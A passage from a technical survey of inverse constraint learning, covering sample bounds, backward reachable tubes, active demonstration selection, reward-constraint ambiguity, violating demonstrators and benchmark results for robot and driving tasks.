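According to Kim and colleagues' result, a learner can identify a soft constraint uniquely only if its tasks supply as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 648 on the 9-by-9 grid. In the space of possible behaviour, the safe policies lie on one side of a flat surface, and determining that surface in 648 dimensions takes 648 independent points on it. Each expert must therefore be optimal and use its whole cost budget, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'.

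Kim and colleagues consider this too much to ask, since a robot doesn't need to know about places it will never have a reason to visit. They assume instead that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, and require good results on average over that distribution. The number of tasks that guarantees this is of the order of

$$K = O\!\left(\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right),$$

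where $T$ is the length of each task, $\epsilon$ the error allowed in each estimated cost, $\delta$ the chance of failure and $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of candidate constraints. The exponential number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. There are $2^{81}$ sets of cells on the 9-by-9 grid, but the logarithm is just 56, and doubling the number of cells roughly doubles the number of tasks.

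The other terms still make the bound impractical. For tasks of 20 steps, an error of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it requires about 95,000 tasks, not counting the unstated constant. The maze experiment used ten. A robot that is safe on average can also be unsafe on a rare task.

### Obstacles and points of no return

Even demonstrations of every possible task can leave it unclear whether a state they never show was itself forbidden. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a tree, with no room to steer around it. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver never gets within 40 metres of the tree at that speed, so no demonstration shows the lorry doing so. At 30 metres, the lorry hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the tree.

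Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning can return the backward reachable tube and not just the failure set. The failure set consists of the states in which the failure has already happened. The tube also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable under the worst disturbances, whatever the controller does. The researchers proved that an expert who has to avoid the failure set and one who has to avoid the whole tube have the same optimal policies, so their demonstrations can't reveal which rule they follow.

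Once the learner has forbidden the tree, its model already predicts that no obedient driver will be 30 metres away at 20 metres per second. In the evidence formula, $q$ for that state is therefore zero, and the factor stays at 1 however many drivers avoid the state. A penalty on size would favour forbidding the tree alone over forbidding the whole tube. A classifier trained to separate unconstrained from expert behaviour does not favour the smaller set. If the unconstrained agent visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube, the ideal classifier marks exactly the tube.

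Experts seldom visit every safe state. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, point out that if the learner's policy visits safe states that the expert did not, the learned unsafe set will include those states too. The set may therefore contain a tree, the states from which a crash is unavoidable, and safe places where the expert never drove.

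Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. One car had strong control over its speed and steering, and the other had weak control. They trained Kim and colleagues' method on about 200 combinations of start and goal for each car, and computed the true tubes separately. The agile car could avoid the obstacle from almost anywhere, so its tube was little larger than the obstacle. The other car's tube was clearly larger. Each learned constraint resembled the tube of the car it was learned from. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments seemed to recover obstacles because they mostly used agile systems.

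The result matters most when an engineer moves a constraint to another vehicle. Suppose a car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs only 25 metres to stop from the same speed. Under the lorry's constraint, the car would have to avoid states from which it could easily stop, which is too cautious but not unsafe.

Applying the car's constraint to the lorry carries a different risk. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the lorry is outside the car's forbidden set but certain to crash. A program that checks only the current state would let the lorry reach that state. A planner that predicts the lorry's motion from its own braking ability would slow it down earlier, because every continuation from that state leads into the forbidden set.

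Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint inferred from a moderately agile system would also make a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow if the more agile system can do everything the less agile one can. Suppose the constraint was inferred from a car and is applied to a lorry. Whenever the lorry can stop before hitting a tree, a car in the same state could stop by copying it, so any state where the car is bound to crash is one where the lorry is too. A planner that looks ahead for the lorry therefore rules out exactly the same states using the car's constraint as it would if it knew where the tree was.

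Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the obstacle itself by learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. They haven't tested this. In the braking example, the states forbidden to both the car and the lorry are the same as those forbidden to the car, so the lorry's data add nothing. The method would gain more from vehicles with different strengths, such as one that brakes hard and another that turns sharply.

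The tube is useful without changes for a robot with the same dynamics. A safety filter has to intervene before a crash becomes unavoidable, so Yang and Sibai use a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe and train a filter on those labels. On four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, this filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels.

### What exploration can add

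If the learner doesn't know the environment's dynamics, it has to explore. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies how to do this efficiently. In each state the learner visits, it observes what the expert would do and where its own action leads. It infers a constraint only where an action that the expert never takes would earn more reward than the expert's behaviour. If the action would earn less, the learner draws no conclusion about whether it is forbidden.

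The paper is less clear about routes that the expert never takes but that would be equally rewarding. Its informal explanation treats them as forbidden, but its formal definition does not. The formal definition is less likely to mistake a habit, such as always turning left, for a constraint.

Yue and colleagues present two strategies. The first, BEAR, goes where the learner's estimates of cost are most uncertain. To bring the error in expected cost down to $\varepsilon$, it needs at most

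$$n = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2\, |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\, \varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, although the number of constraint sets grows exponentially. Halving the error quadruples the samples.

Much of the bound's size comes from $\sigma$, which grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour. Here too, halving that difference roughly quadruples the bound, so weak temptations make it much larger. $\sigma$ also grows as the agent looks further ahead. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, with everything else fixed, multiplies the bound by more than a million.

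The second strategy, PCSE, explores only with policies that might still be optimal. Its bound is never worse than BEAR's and can be much better when the budget is tight and violations have a clearly higher cost than safe actions. On four grids where 5 per cent of moves did not go as intended, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six strategies.

On two of those grids, however, the match between the inferred and true constraints levelled off below a perfect score, because the learner missed the constraints that made no difference to the expert's best route. More exploration of this kind can't find them, because the learner uses it to learn how the environment works and what the expert does, and the expert would do the same without those constraints.

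### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can ask for a particular demonstration can choose a task in which the doubtful constraint would matter. The Gaussian-process method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does this in repeated rounds:

1. Find the points where existing demonstrations press against the unknown boundary, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
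2. Draw several plausible boundaries from it.
3. On each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to press against the boundary at that point.
5. Obtain a demonstration for each pair and return to the first step.

The obstacle could bulge outwards or curve inwards at the chosen point, so the learner requests one demonstration suited to each possibility.

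In simulation, the December 2025 paper compared this active method with choosing starts and goals at random. On three obstacles for a wheeled robot, the active method classified 99.56 to 100 per cent of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.92 to 99.12 per cent for random choice. For a quadcopter, the active method classified 99.19 per cent correctly and random choice 94.23 per cent. These differences understate the improvement, because most points are far from the boundary and easy to classify. On the hardest of the three wheeled-robot obstacles, the error rate was 5.1 per cent with random choice and 0.4 per cent with the active method.

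An optimiser supplied the simulated demonstrations, so they met the method's assumption of local optimality. A human demonstrator would also need the right to refuse, because the algorithm can choose unsafe starts and goals. It accepts most of them if the model assigns at least a 55 per cent probability that they are safe, but for one of its choices the minimum is 30 per cent.

### Data that would settle a dispute

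In the bridge example, how strongly avoiding the ford suggests a prohibition depends on the task. With the lower bridge closed, an agent on the original journey would use a permitted ford with probability 0.047, so each agent who avoids it is only weak evidence of a prohibition. If the destination were instead on the far bank beside the ford, three minutes away by the ford and six by the upper bridge, 95 per cent of agents would use the ford if it were permitted. One agent who took the bridge would then multiply the likelihood of a prohibition by 21, as much as 63 agents who avoid the ford on the original journey. If the first agent used the ford, it would have to be permitted, assuming demonstrators never break the rules.

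Sometimes the learner needs demonstrations with a different reward or vehicle, not just a different destination. Settling the two undecided cells on the 5-by-5 grid would require changing the reward, for instance by putting a prize in one of them that is worth the detour. If a demonstrator collects the prize, the cell is safe, and if a perfect optimiser leaves it there, the cell is unsafe. To distinguish the tree itself from the states in which a lorry is certain to hit it, the learner needs to see a vehicle with better brakes. If a car comes within 30 metres of the tree at 20 metres per second and stops before hitting it, being in that state was not itself a violation.

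## When the reward is unknown or the demonstrator breaks the constraints

A well-chosen task can show whether something is forbidden only if the learner knows what the demonstrators want and they never break the rules. Qadri and colleagues list trajectories from safe experts, and the reward functions those experts pursue, among the standard inputs to constraint learning. With human demonstrators, both assumptions often fail. A driver may have preferences that the reward function omits, and may also speed. Researchers disagree about how much a learner can tolerate these failures, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

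### A strong dislike looks like a prohibition

Suppose drivers can reach a market through a forest in 10 minutes or around it in 12, and all of them go around. The forest road may be closed, or it may be open but so unpleasant that the trip feels 12 minutes longer. If each minute reduces the reward by 1 and $\beta = 1$, a driver who dislikes the road this much takes it about once in 22,000 trips. A hundred such drivers would all go around with probability 0.995, compared with 1 if the road is closed. Even with ten thousand drivers, all of them going around is only 1.6 times as likely if the road is closed as if it is open but unpleasant.

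The two explanations are easy to tell apart on a different task. If flooding lengthens the way around to 30 minutes, nearly all drivers who dislike the forest road will still take it, unless it is closed. Seeing one driver go around then multiplies the odds of a closure by about 3,000.

Rewards are ambiguous even without constraints. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a result from econometrics: behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish a reward $r$ from

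$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $\Phi$ assigns any bounded number to each state. Along a journey, the amount subtracted at one step cancels the amount added at the next, so every way of continuing from a given state gains or loses the same total. This ambiguity does no harm to constraint inference in the same environment, because all these rewards predict the same nominal behaviour. The harmful ambiguity is the one in the forest, where a change in the reward does the work of a prohibition.

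### What a fixed reward buys

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that the reward is known, as do most researchers in the field. For example, if drivers are known to care only about time, 88 per cent of them should use a forest road when it is open. Ten drivers all going around it is then 1.7 billion times as likely if the road is closed as if it is open.

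That factor is just as large when the drivers only dislike forests. As with the hill road in the previous section, the wrong reward creates a false constraint that lasts until somebody uses the forest road. If the dislike is worth 7 minutes, the chance that at least one of a hundred drivers uses the road is 49 per cent, and with a thousand drivers the chance is close to 100 per cent. If the dislike is worth 12 minutes, an even chance requires about 15,000 drivers.

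One remedy is to measure the reward where the constraint is absent, as Scobee and Sastry did when they recorded people crossing a room without the obstacle. Lindner and colleagues instead use convex safe sets, which don't require knowing the reward but forbid any behaviour that isn't a mixture of the demonstrations. Neither method helps when the only recordings are of constrained behaviour and the learner is meant to go beyond them.

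### One violation rules out a true constraint

The hard likelihood and greedy search both rule out any constraint that a demonstration breaks. This protects the learner from false constraints, but it also removes true ones. If each demonstrator has a 1% chance of breaking a real constraint, that constraint remains a candidate after $N$ demonstrations with probability $0.99^N$, or about 0.37 when $N = 100$. Once it is ruled out, later demonstrations that obey it cannot restore it.

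In the bridge example, suppose 1 per cent of travellers cross the forbidden lower bridge and 4.7 per cent of the rest use the permitted ford. A learner that forbids every unused route classifies both routes correctly only if somebody uses the ford and nobody uses the lower bridge.

| Demonstrations | Lower bridge still a candidate | Somebody has used the ford | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
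| 36 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The learner does best with 36 demonstrations, and further demonstrations make its answer worse. A penalty on size would help it leave the ford open with fewer demonstrations, but would not help with the lower bridge.

Ruling out a true constraint can also lead the learner to infer a false one. In the earlier example with seven routes, private land and marsh were forbidden and gravel was allowed. Suppose nine of ten demonstrators take the permitted route and the tenth walks through the marsh on route 6. The learner can no longer forbid marsh, but it still has to explain why nobody used the other two marsh routes, both of which also cross gravel. Greedy search therefore forbids gravel as well as private land. A Bayesian learner with the hard likelihood makes the same mistake. With a prior of 0.2 for each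 constraint, its probability that gravel is forbidden is about 0.2 if all ten demonstrators obey the constraints, and above 0.99 if one of them crosses the marsh.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses a likelihood of this kind for robots. The likelihood is 1 if a constraint is consistent with the KKT conditions of every demonstration and 0 otherwise, so a Bayesian update rules out the inconsistent constraints and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The robot then plans routes that are safe with a chosen probability and updates its belief using what it senses on the way. For slightly inefficient demonstrators, the method relaxes the optimality conditions but still requires every demonstration to be safe. One unsafe demonstration therefore gives the true constraint a probability of zero, which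 the robot's later observations can't raise.

### Prices and budgets for violations

Like BICRL, a learner can avoid this by penalizing violations instead of treating them as impossible. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's problem to penalties and to environments with random outcomes. Its method adds a learned penalty to the known reward.

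This brings back the ambiguity between rewards and constraints. Suppose 99 travellers take the upper bridge and one takes the lower, which is two minutes quicker. The best-fitting penalty for crossing the lower bridge is 6.6 minutes. This penalty reflects how often travellers slip, not how dangerous the lion is. An agent with that penalty would take the lower bridge 97 per cent of the time on a journey where it saved ten minutes.

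Gaurav and colleagues instead learn a soft constraint. Their method alternates between two steps. With a cost function $c$ and a budget $\alpha$, the learner first finds the policy that earns the most reward within the budget, and adds it to a collection $\Pi$. It then changes the cost function to

$$c = \arg\max_{c'}\, \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E, c') \leq \alpha,$$

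where $J(\pi, c')$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This makes even the cheapest policy in the collection as costly as possible while keeping the expert within budget. Because the condition on the expert concerns an average, a single bad demonstration cannot rule out the true constraint.

Gaurav and colleagues proved that the process ends with a policy that reproduces the expert's trajectories, assuming non-negative rewards, finitely many policies and only one policy that earns exactly what the expert earns. The result shows little about the constraint, however, because the proof uses a cost function proportional to the reward. The function is scaled so that the expert's cost equals the budget, which means that any policy that earns more than the expert exceeds the budget. "Earn no more than the expert did" is a valid soft constraint for any demonstrator,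 including one who is merely lazy, and it would be useless as a safety rule in another task.

The practical algorithm loses the guarantee because it raises the average cost of a mixture of the policies instead of the cost of the lowest-cost policy. It also gives less weight to policies and trajectories that resemble the expert's, so that it doesn't raise and lower the cost of the same states at once. In tests, it recovered constraints more accurately than the 2021 method of Anwar and colleagues and a method based on adversarial imitation. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints, averaged over five runs.

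| Task | Adversarial imitation | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole balancing, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole balancing, stay near the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The pole-balancing tasks suit a soft constraint because the cart can start inside the high-cost region and has to move out of it. An expert who starts there has violated a hard constraint before acting. On HalfCheetah, the older method reproduced the expert's behaviour more closely than the newer one (a dissimilarity of 7.5 against 10.2), even though its constraint had seven times the error. Both dissimilarities varied widely between runs.

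Gaurav and colleagues also made the agent slip in random directions on the first grid. The error fell from 0.08 with no slips to 0.02 when the agent slipped on 10 per cent of moves, and returned to 0.08 when it slipped on half of them. They suggest that a few slips help because the agent visits more states, but that many slips make the demonstrations too noisy.

To test on real drivers, they used about 100 trajectories from a set of German motorway recordings. All three methods learned that faster cars need larger gaps. At about 40 metres per second, their method learned a minimum gap of 125 to 150 metres between the cars' centres, and the other two learned 160 to 180 metres. Their method also assigned high cost to fewer of the situations drivers had actually been in than the other two did, but the accuracy of the results can't be measured because nobody knows the drivers' true constraint.

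The method still needs a known reward, learns only one constraint and requires many rounds of training. It also needs a budget chosen in advance. Doubling both the costs and the budget changes nothing, but the network can't always scale its costs this way because they can't exceed 1. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on the grids, the learned constraints marked more states as costly and became less accurate. If the demonstrations are suboptimal, they expect the method to find some other constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal.

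A budget also lets an agent break a constraint deliberately as often as the demonstrators broke it by accident. If one traveller in a hundred crosses the lower bridge by mistake, a budget that fits the data permits one crossing per hundred trips. An agent that maximises reward will use the whole budget, crossing on the trips where it saves the most time. The chance constraints of McPherson and colleagues don't allow this trading between trips, because they cap the risk of each action separately.

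### Constraints that hold for every plausible cost

If the demonstrators' reward is roughly known, the learner can consider every plausible reward and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) does this with the KKT conditions. The program solves for the unknown cost parameters $\gamma$ together with the constraint parameters and the multipliers. If the cost is linear in $\gamma$, this can remain a mixed-integer linear program. A state counts as guaranteed unsafe only if it is unsafe under every combination of cost and constraint that fits the demonstrations.

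In the earlier example of a robot on a rail, the robot's target was position 3 and it stopped at 2. Suppose the learner knows the target but not the strength of the pull towards it, so the cost is $\gamma(x-3)^2$ with $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 10. The multiplier is then $2\gamma$, which is positive for every value in the range, so there must be a barrier at 2. If the learner doesn't know the target either, the robot may have stopped at 2 because that was its target, and the barrier could be anywhere from 2 upwards.

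What the learner can infer therefore depends on the range of behaviour that the uncertain costs can explain, not on the number of unknown parameters. Chou and colleagues show this with two descriptions of a demonstrator who goes around a box. The first has two parameters, each between $-5$ and 5. Negative values describe someone who wants the longest possible path. Such a person might make the same detour without the box, so the learner can guarantee nothing. The second has twenty parameters, all positive, so every version of the demonstrator dislikes long paths, and the learner recovers the box exactly from the same demonstrations.

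They also tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to avoid two buildings and respect limits on its controls, tilt and turning speed. The constraints had 23 unknown parameters. Six computed demonstrations minimised a cost with six weights, all equal to 1. The learner was given only the range of each weight, 0.01 to 3, and solved the program in 19.4 seconds. It identified the unsafe regions better than the 2019 sampling method, even though that method was given the exact cost. None of the weights could be negative, so this test resembled the second, easier description of the box.

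With suboptimal demonstrators, the program minimises the mismatch with the optimality conditions, and the guarantees no longer hold. It still recovered all 15 constraint parameters for a robot bartender from five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, though in this case the cost was known. As in the uncertainty-aware method, the demonstrations must still be safe. The network version by Zhang and colleagues is less strict, because its training loss penalises forbidden values on demonstrated steps without ruling them out.

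### Learning rewards and constraints together

A learner can also try to infer the reward and the constraints from the same demonstrations, but it then needs a rule for deciding how much of the behaviour to attribute to each. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Jang and colleagues that attributes as much as it can to hand-chosen task features and the rest to constraints. In the forest example, the drivers' detour would count as a preference if "forest" were one of those features and as a constraint otherwise. In another method, Liu and Zhu assume that rewards and constraints are both weighted sums of features, so each candidate reward has a single best constraint.

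Shah and colleagues use variety among demonstrators. Their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), assumes that $K$ types of demonstrator have different preferences but obey the same hard constraints, and that the recordings carry no labels. Each type $k$ makes up a share $\rho_k$ of the demonstrations and has its own weights for features of the environment, which give a trajectory the reward $R_k(\xi)$. The likelihood of a demonstration is

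$$P(\xi \mid C) = \mathbb{1}^C(\xi) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)},$$

where $Z_k(C)$ is the normalising sum for type $k$. The learner repeats three steps until the likelihood settles:

1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each type.
2. Update the types' shares and refit their weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, counting each trajectory in proportion to those probabilities.
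3. Search greedily among the states that no demonstrator visited, adding the one that raises the joint likelihood most, until the gain falls below a threshold.

Shah and colleagues illustrate MOCI on a 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks, water and normal ground. One simulated expert prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. They drew ten trajectories from each expert and shuffled them together. MOCI separated the two experts, inferred that each strongly preferred the correct terrain, and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden several permitted tiles that neither expert had visited, including one near the top right.

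Both experts' true weights also included a dislike of water, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method separates a dislike from a prohibition. The learner fits the weights first, while it still treats water as permitted. Since no demonstrated path crosses water, the fitted weights represent some of the avoidance as dislike. If that dislike were so strong that fewer than about 5 per cent of the model's paths crossed a water tile, forbidding the tile would gain less than a threshold of 0.05, and the search would leave it permitted.

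On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for maximum-likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. For an all-or-nothing constraint, this error is the share of cells with the wrong label, so MOCI mislabelled less than one of the 25 cells on average, while maximum-likelihood constraint inference mislabelled about six. MOCI took 2.4 times as long as maximum-likelihood constraint inference and about a thirteenth as long as Anwar and colleagues' method.

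Separating the experts seems to explain little of this advantage. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with a single type, which made it fit one set of weights to both experts. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, its error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets. Adding the second type consistently improved the fit, but only by 0.033 in log-likelihood per trajectory, less than the search's threshold of 0.05 for adding a constraint. With two types, 13 per cent of the states that MOCI marked as forbidden were permitted, and it missed 4.5 per cent of the forbidden states.

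False positives were most common with a single demonstration and became rarer with more. With 20 demonstrations, they became slightly more common as the grid grew from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10, because the same paths covered a smaller share of it. The highest threshold tested, 2, produced the fewest false positives. But at that threshold the search adds a constraint only if it removes at least 86 per cent of the expected behaviour, so the search can easily miss real constraints.

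MOCI requires the number of types in advance and handles only hard constraints. It also requires demonstrators who never break a constraint, because it removes every state they visited from the list of candidates before the search begins. If one trajectory in a hundred violates a given constraint, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty trajectories does so, in which case MOCI cannot infer that constraint.

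## How much the search method changes the inferred constraints

A learner may infer the wrong constraints because of its search method or because of the data and assumptions it started from. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) attributes weak results on several benchmark tasks to the complicated optimisation that constraint learning usually involves. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points to the practice of returning one constraint when several fit the data. The source of the error affects where effort should go, since a more thorough search does not help if the best-scoring constraint set is wrong.

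### Four sources of error

Errors in the inferred constraints can come from a poor optimum, too little data, a wrong objective or a wrong hypothesis space. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true constraints and can often tell these causes apart by comparing the true set's score under the learner's objective with the score of the set the learner returned.

If the true constraint set scores higher than the set the search returned, the search stopped at a poor optimum. In the example with seven routes, the set returned by greedy search forbids gravel as well as private land and marsh. Both this set and the true one make the demonstrated route certain, so with a penalty of 1 per constraint they score −3 and −2 respectively.

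If the true constraint set scores lower than the inferred one, a better search can't help, but more demonstrations might. For example, say only the lower bridge is forbidden, but ten travellers avoid both it and the ford. If there is no penalty for extra constraints, forbidding both scores higher than forbidding only the lower bridge. The error comes from too little data, because the true set scores higher once a traveller uses the ford.

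More data does not correct an error caused by a wrong objective. Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule ignores the number of demonstrations, so the inferred constraints would still permit their forbidden diagonal move after a million demonstrations, as they did after a hundred.

If the hypothesis space is wrong, the learner can't score the true constraint, as with the rule about drying off before recharging. *ILCL* addresses this kind of error in its experiments by giving every method the same features related to the true constraint. Unless one of those features already records the past, the competing constraint learners could not represent such a rule, however much they searched.

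### The 2022 benchmark

Liu, Luo and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier papers had mostly tested methods on small, hand-made environments. It has five simulated robot tasks, each with a limit on the robot's horizontal position, and two motorway driving tasks that use 3,041 scenarios from recordings of real traffic. In one driving task the car must stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

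Nobody knows the exact constraints that real drivers follow, so the researchers trained artificial experts on constraints of their own choosing. They recorded these experts and discarded any trajectory that broke a constraint. They then compared four methods, all of which train neural networks:

- An adversarial method, adapted from imitation learning, adds the logarithm of each step's constraint score to the reward.
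- A binary classifier learns to separate expert trajectories from the agent's.
- The maximum entropy method is the 2021 algorithm of Anwar and colleagues.
- A new variational method learns a distribution over constraint scores.

In the variational method, the network returns two numbers for each state-action pair, which define a Beta distribution over scores from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08, so the second expresses much more confidence that the score is close to 0.5. Training maximises

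$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the scores, $q$ for the learned distribution and $p$ for the prior. The first term favours scores that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps the distribution close to the prior. Because each pair has its own Beta distribution, the method can't represent an either-or explanation, such as a town where either both gates or both roads are closed.

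The table shows each trained agent's average reward before its first violation and, in brackets, the share of test runs that contained a violation.

| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,480 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,020 (40%) | 3,810 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,210 (0%) | 12,000 (0%) | 8,550 (0%) | 13,700 (2%) |
| Pendulum | 0.9 (100%) | 5.7 (58%) | 1.0 (73%) | 6.6 (39%) |
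| Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 141 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Driving, speed | −19.3 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Driving, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

The average violation rate over the seven tasks was 23 per cent for the variational method, 25 for the adversarial method, 36 for the classifier and 42 for maximum entropy. The variational method also earned the most reward on four tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute its results to caution, because its agent has to satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution. They conclude that no method is consistently best. On the motorway task, the adversarial method had the fewest violations, but its agent drove badly.

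Violation rates on HalfCheetah ranged from 0 to 47 per cent across the four methods, although all four had the same demonstrations and the same known reward. The differences must therefore come from the objectives, the training of the constraint network or the training of the agent, and these scores don't show how much each contributed. Some agents did better with learned constraints than agents trained on the true ones, so the scores partly measure how well the agent's training went.

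The ranking also depends on data quality. Liu and colleagues added random actions to the HalfCheetah experts' behaviour until 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. The adversarial method and the classifier deteriorated most. Maximum entropy had the highest average violation rate on clean data but was the most robust, though it also did much worse at 80 per cent.

Random noise in the robots' movements did little harm until its scale reached about 0.1. Moderate noise reduced violations for the maximum entropy method and the classifier because it led them to infer stricter constraints. When the speed and distance limits both applied to the car, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply.

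### Using ordinary reward inference instead

Hugessen and colleagues argue that one layer of the usual training procedure is unnecessary. With a known reward $r$, constraint learning can be written as the nested problem

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \bigl[J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c)\bigr],$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The agent looks for the best policy given the reward and the weighted cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the cost counts, and the learner adjusts the cost function $c$ to make the expert look as good as possible compared with the agent.

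Only the product $\lambda c$ appears in the formula. A cost of 0.5 with a multiplier of 10 has the same effect as a cost of 5 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner may multiply any cost function by any positive number, it can therefore drop $\lambda$ and solve

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ \bigl[J(\pi_E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c)\bigr].$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner starts from a known reward and infers only a correction to it. Anwar and colleagues' network doesn't meet the condition because its output can't exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues use a network without that limit, but their basic version clips its output to between 0 and 20, which breaks the condition slightly.

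The improved version replaces the clipping with a penalty on costs along the expert's trajectories. It also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks and periodically resets the last layer of the agent's network. The penalty helped most, while the other two changes helped slightly together but not individually.

Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on the benchmark's five robot tasks, with five runs of five million steps for each. They compared both with maximum entropy on four summary statistics for reward and four for violation rate. The basic version had significantly fewer violations on three of the four violation statistics. The improved version got significantly more reward on all four reward statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three of the violation statistics. When 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained violations,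 the improved version again got more reward than maximum entropy, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. Both methods kept violations near zero.

This is good evidence that the extra layer isn't needed for good results on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it makes results worse. The new method used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the benchmark's. When Hugessen and colleagues tried maximum entropy with that algorithm, it performed poorly, and none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently. They therefore don't claim that reward inference is always better. Results varied widely between runs, and in two of the five tasks the uncertainty ranges of the new versions overlapped with maximum entropy's. The comparison also left out the variational method, which had the lowest average violation rate in the original benchmark.

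A reward correction may also need less data than an explicit constraint. Yue and colleagues found that, with other terms equal, the upper bound on the number of samples is lower for the correction by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The real difference may be smaller. Like any penalty, though, the correction can fail when a new task offers a large enough reward.

Hugessen and colleagues point out that a learner can treat the correction as a cost in the new task and fit a new multiplier large enough to keep a reward-maximising agent off the lower bridge. This works only if permitted places have a cost of almost zero, because with a budget of zero, even a small leftover cost would rule out the ford. The penalty in the improved version lowers costs only where the expert went, so it doesn't directly lower the cost of a permitted ford that the expert never used.

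The follow-up post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applied the method to a small robot car that was rewarded for speed and had to learn from an expert to stay in its lane. On the larger of two simulated tracks, the car spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as one trained only for speed. It left the lane more often than cars trained by full reward inference or with a hand-designed reward, but those cars hardly moved forward. The trained policy made a few successful turns on a real track.

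### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have confirmed that the 2021 maximum entropy method is a weak baseline, but they don't show which part of a method matters. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues returned to the benchmark's HalfCheetah task with only the KKT part of their method. It had fewer violations and higher reward than maximum entropy and the classifier, and was about level with the adversarial method, although the older methods had additional data from interacting with the environment. The test did not include the variational method, and it left little room for improvement because the adversarial method had already reached zero violations on HalfCheetah in 2022.

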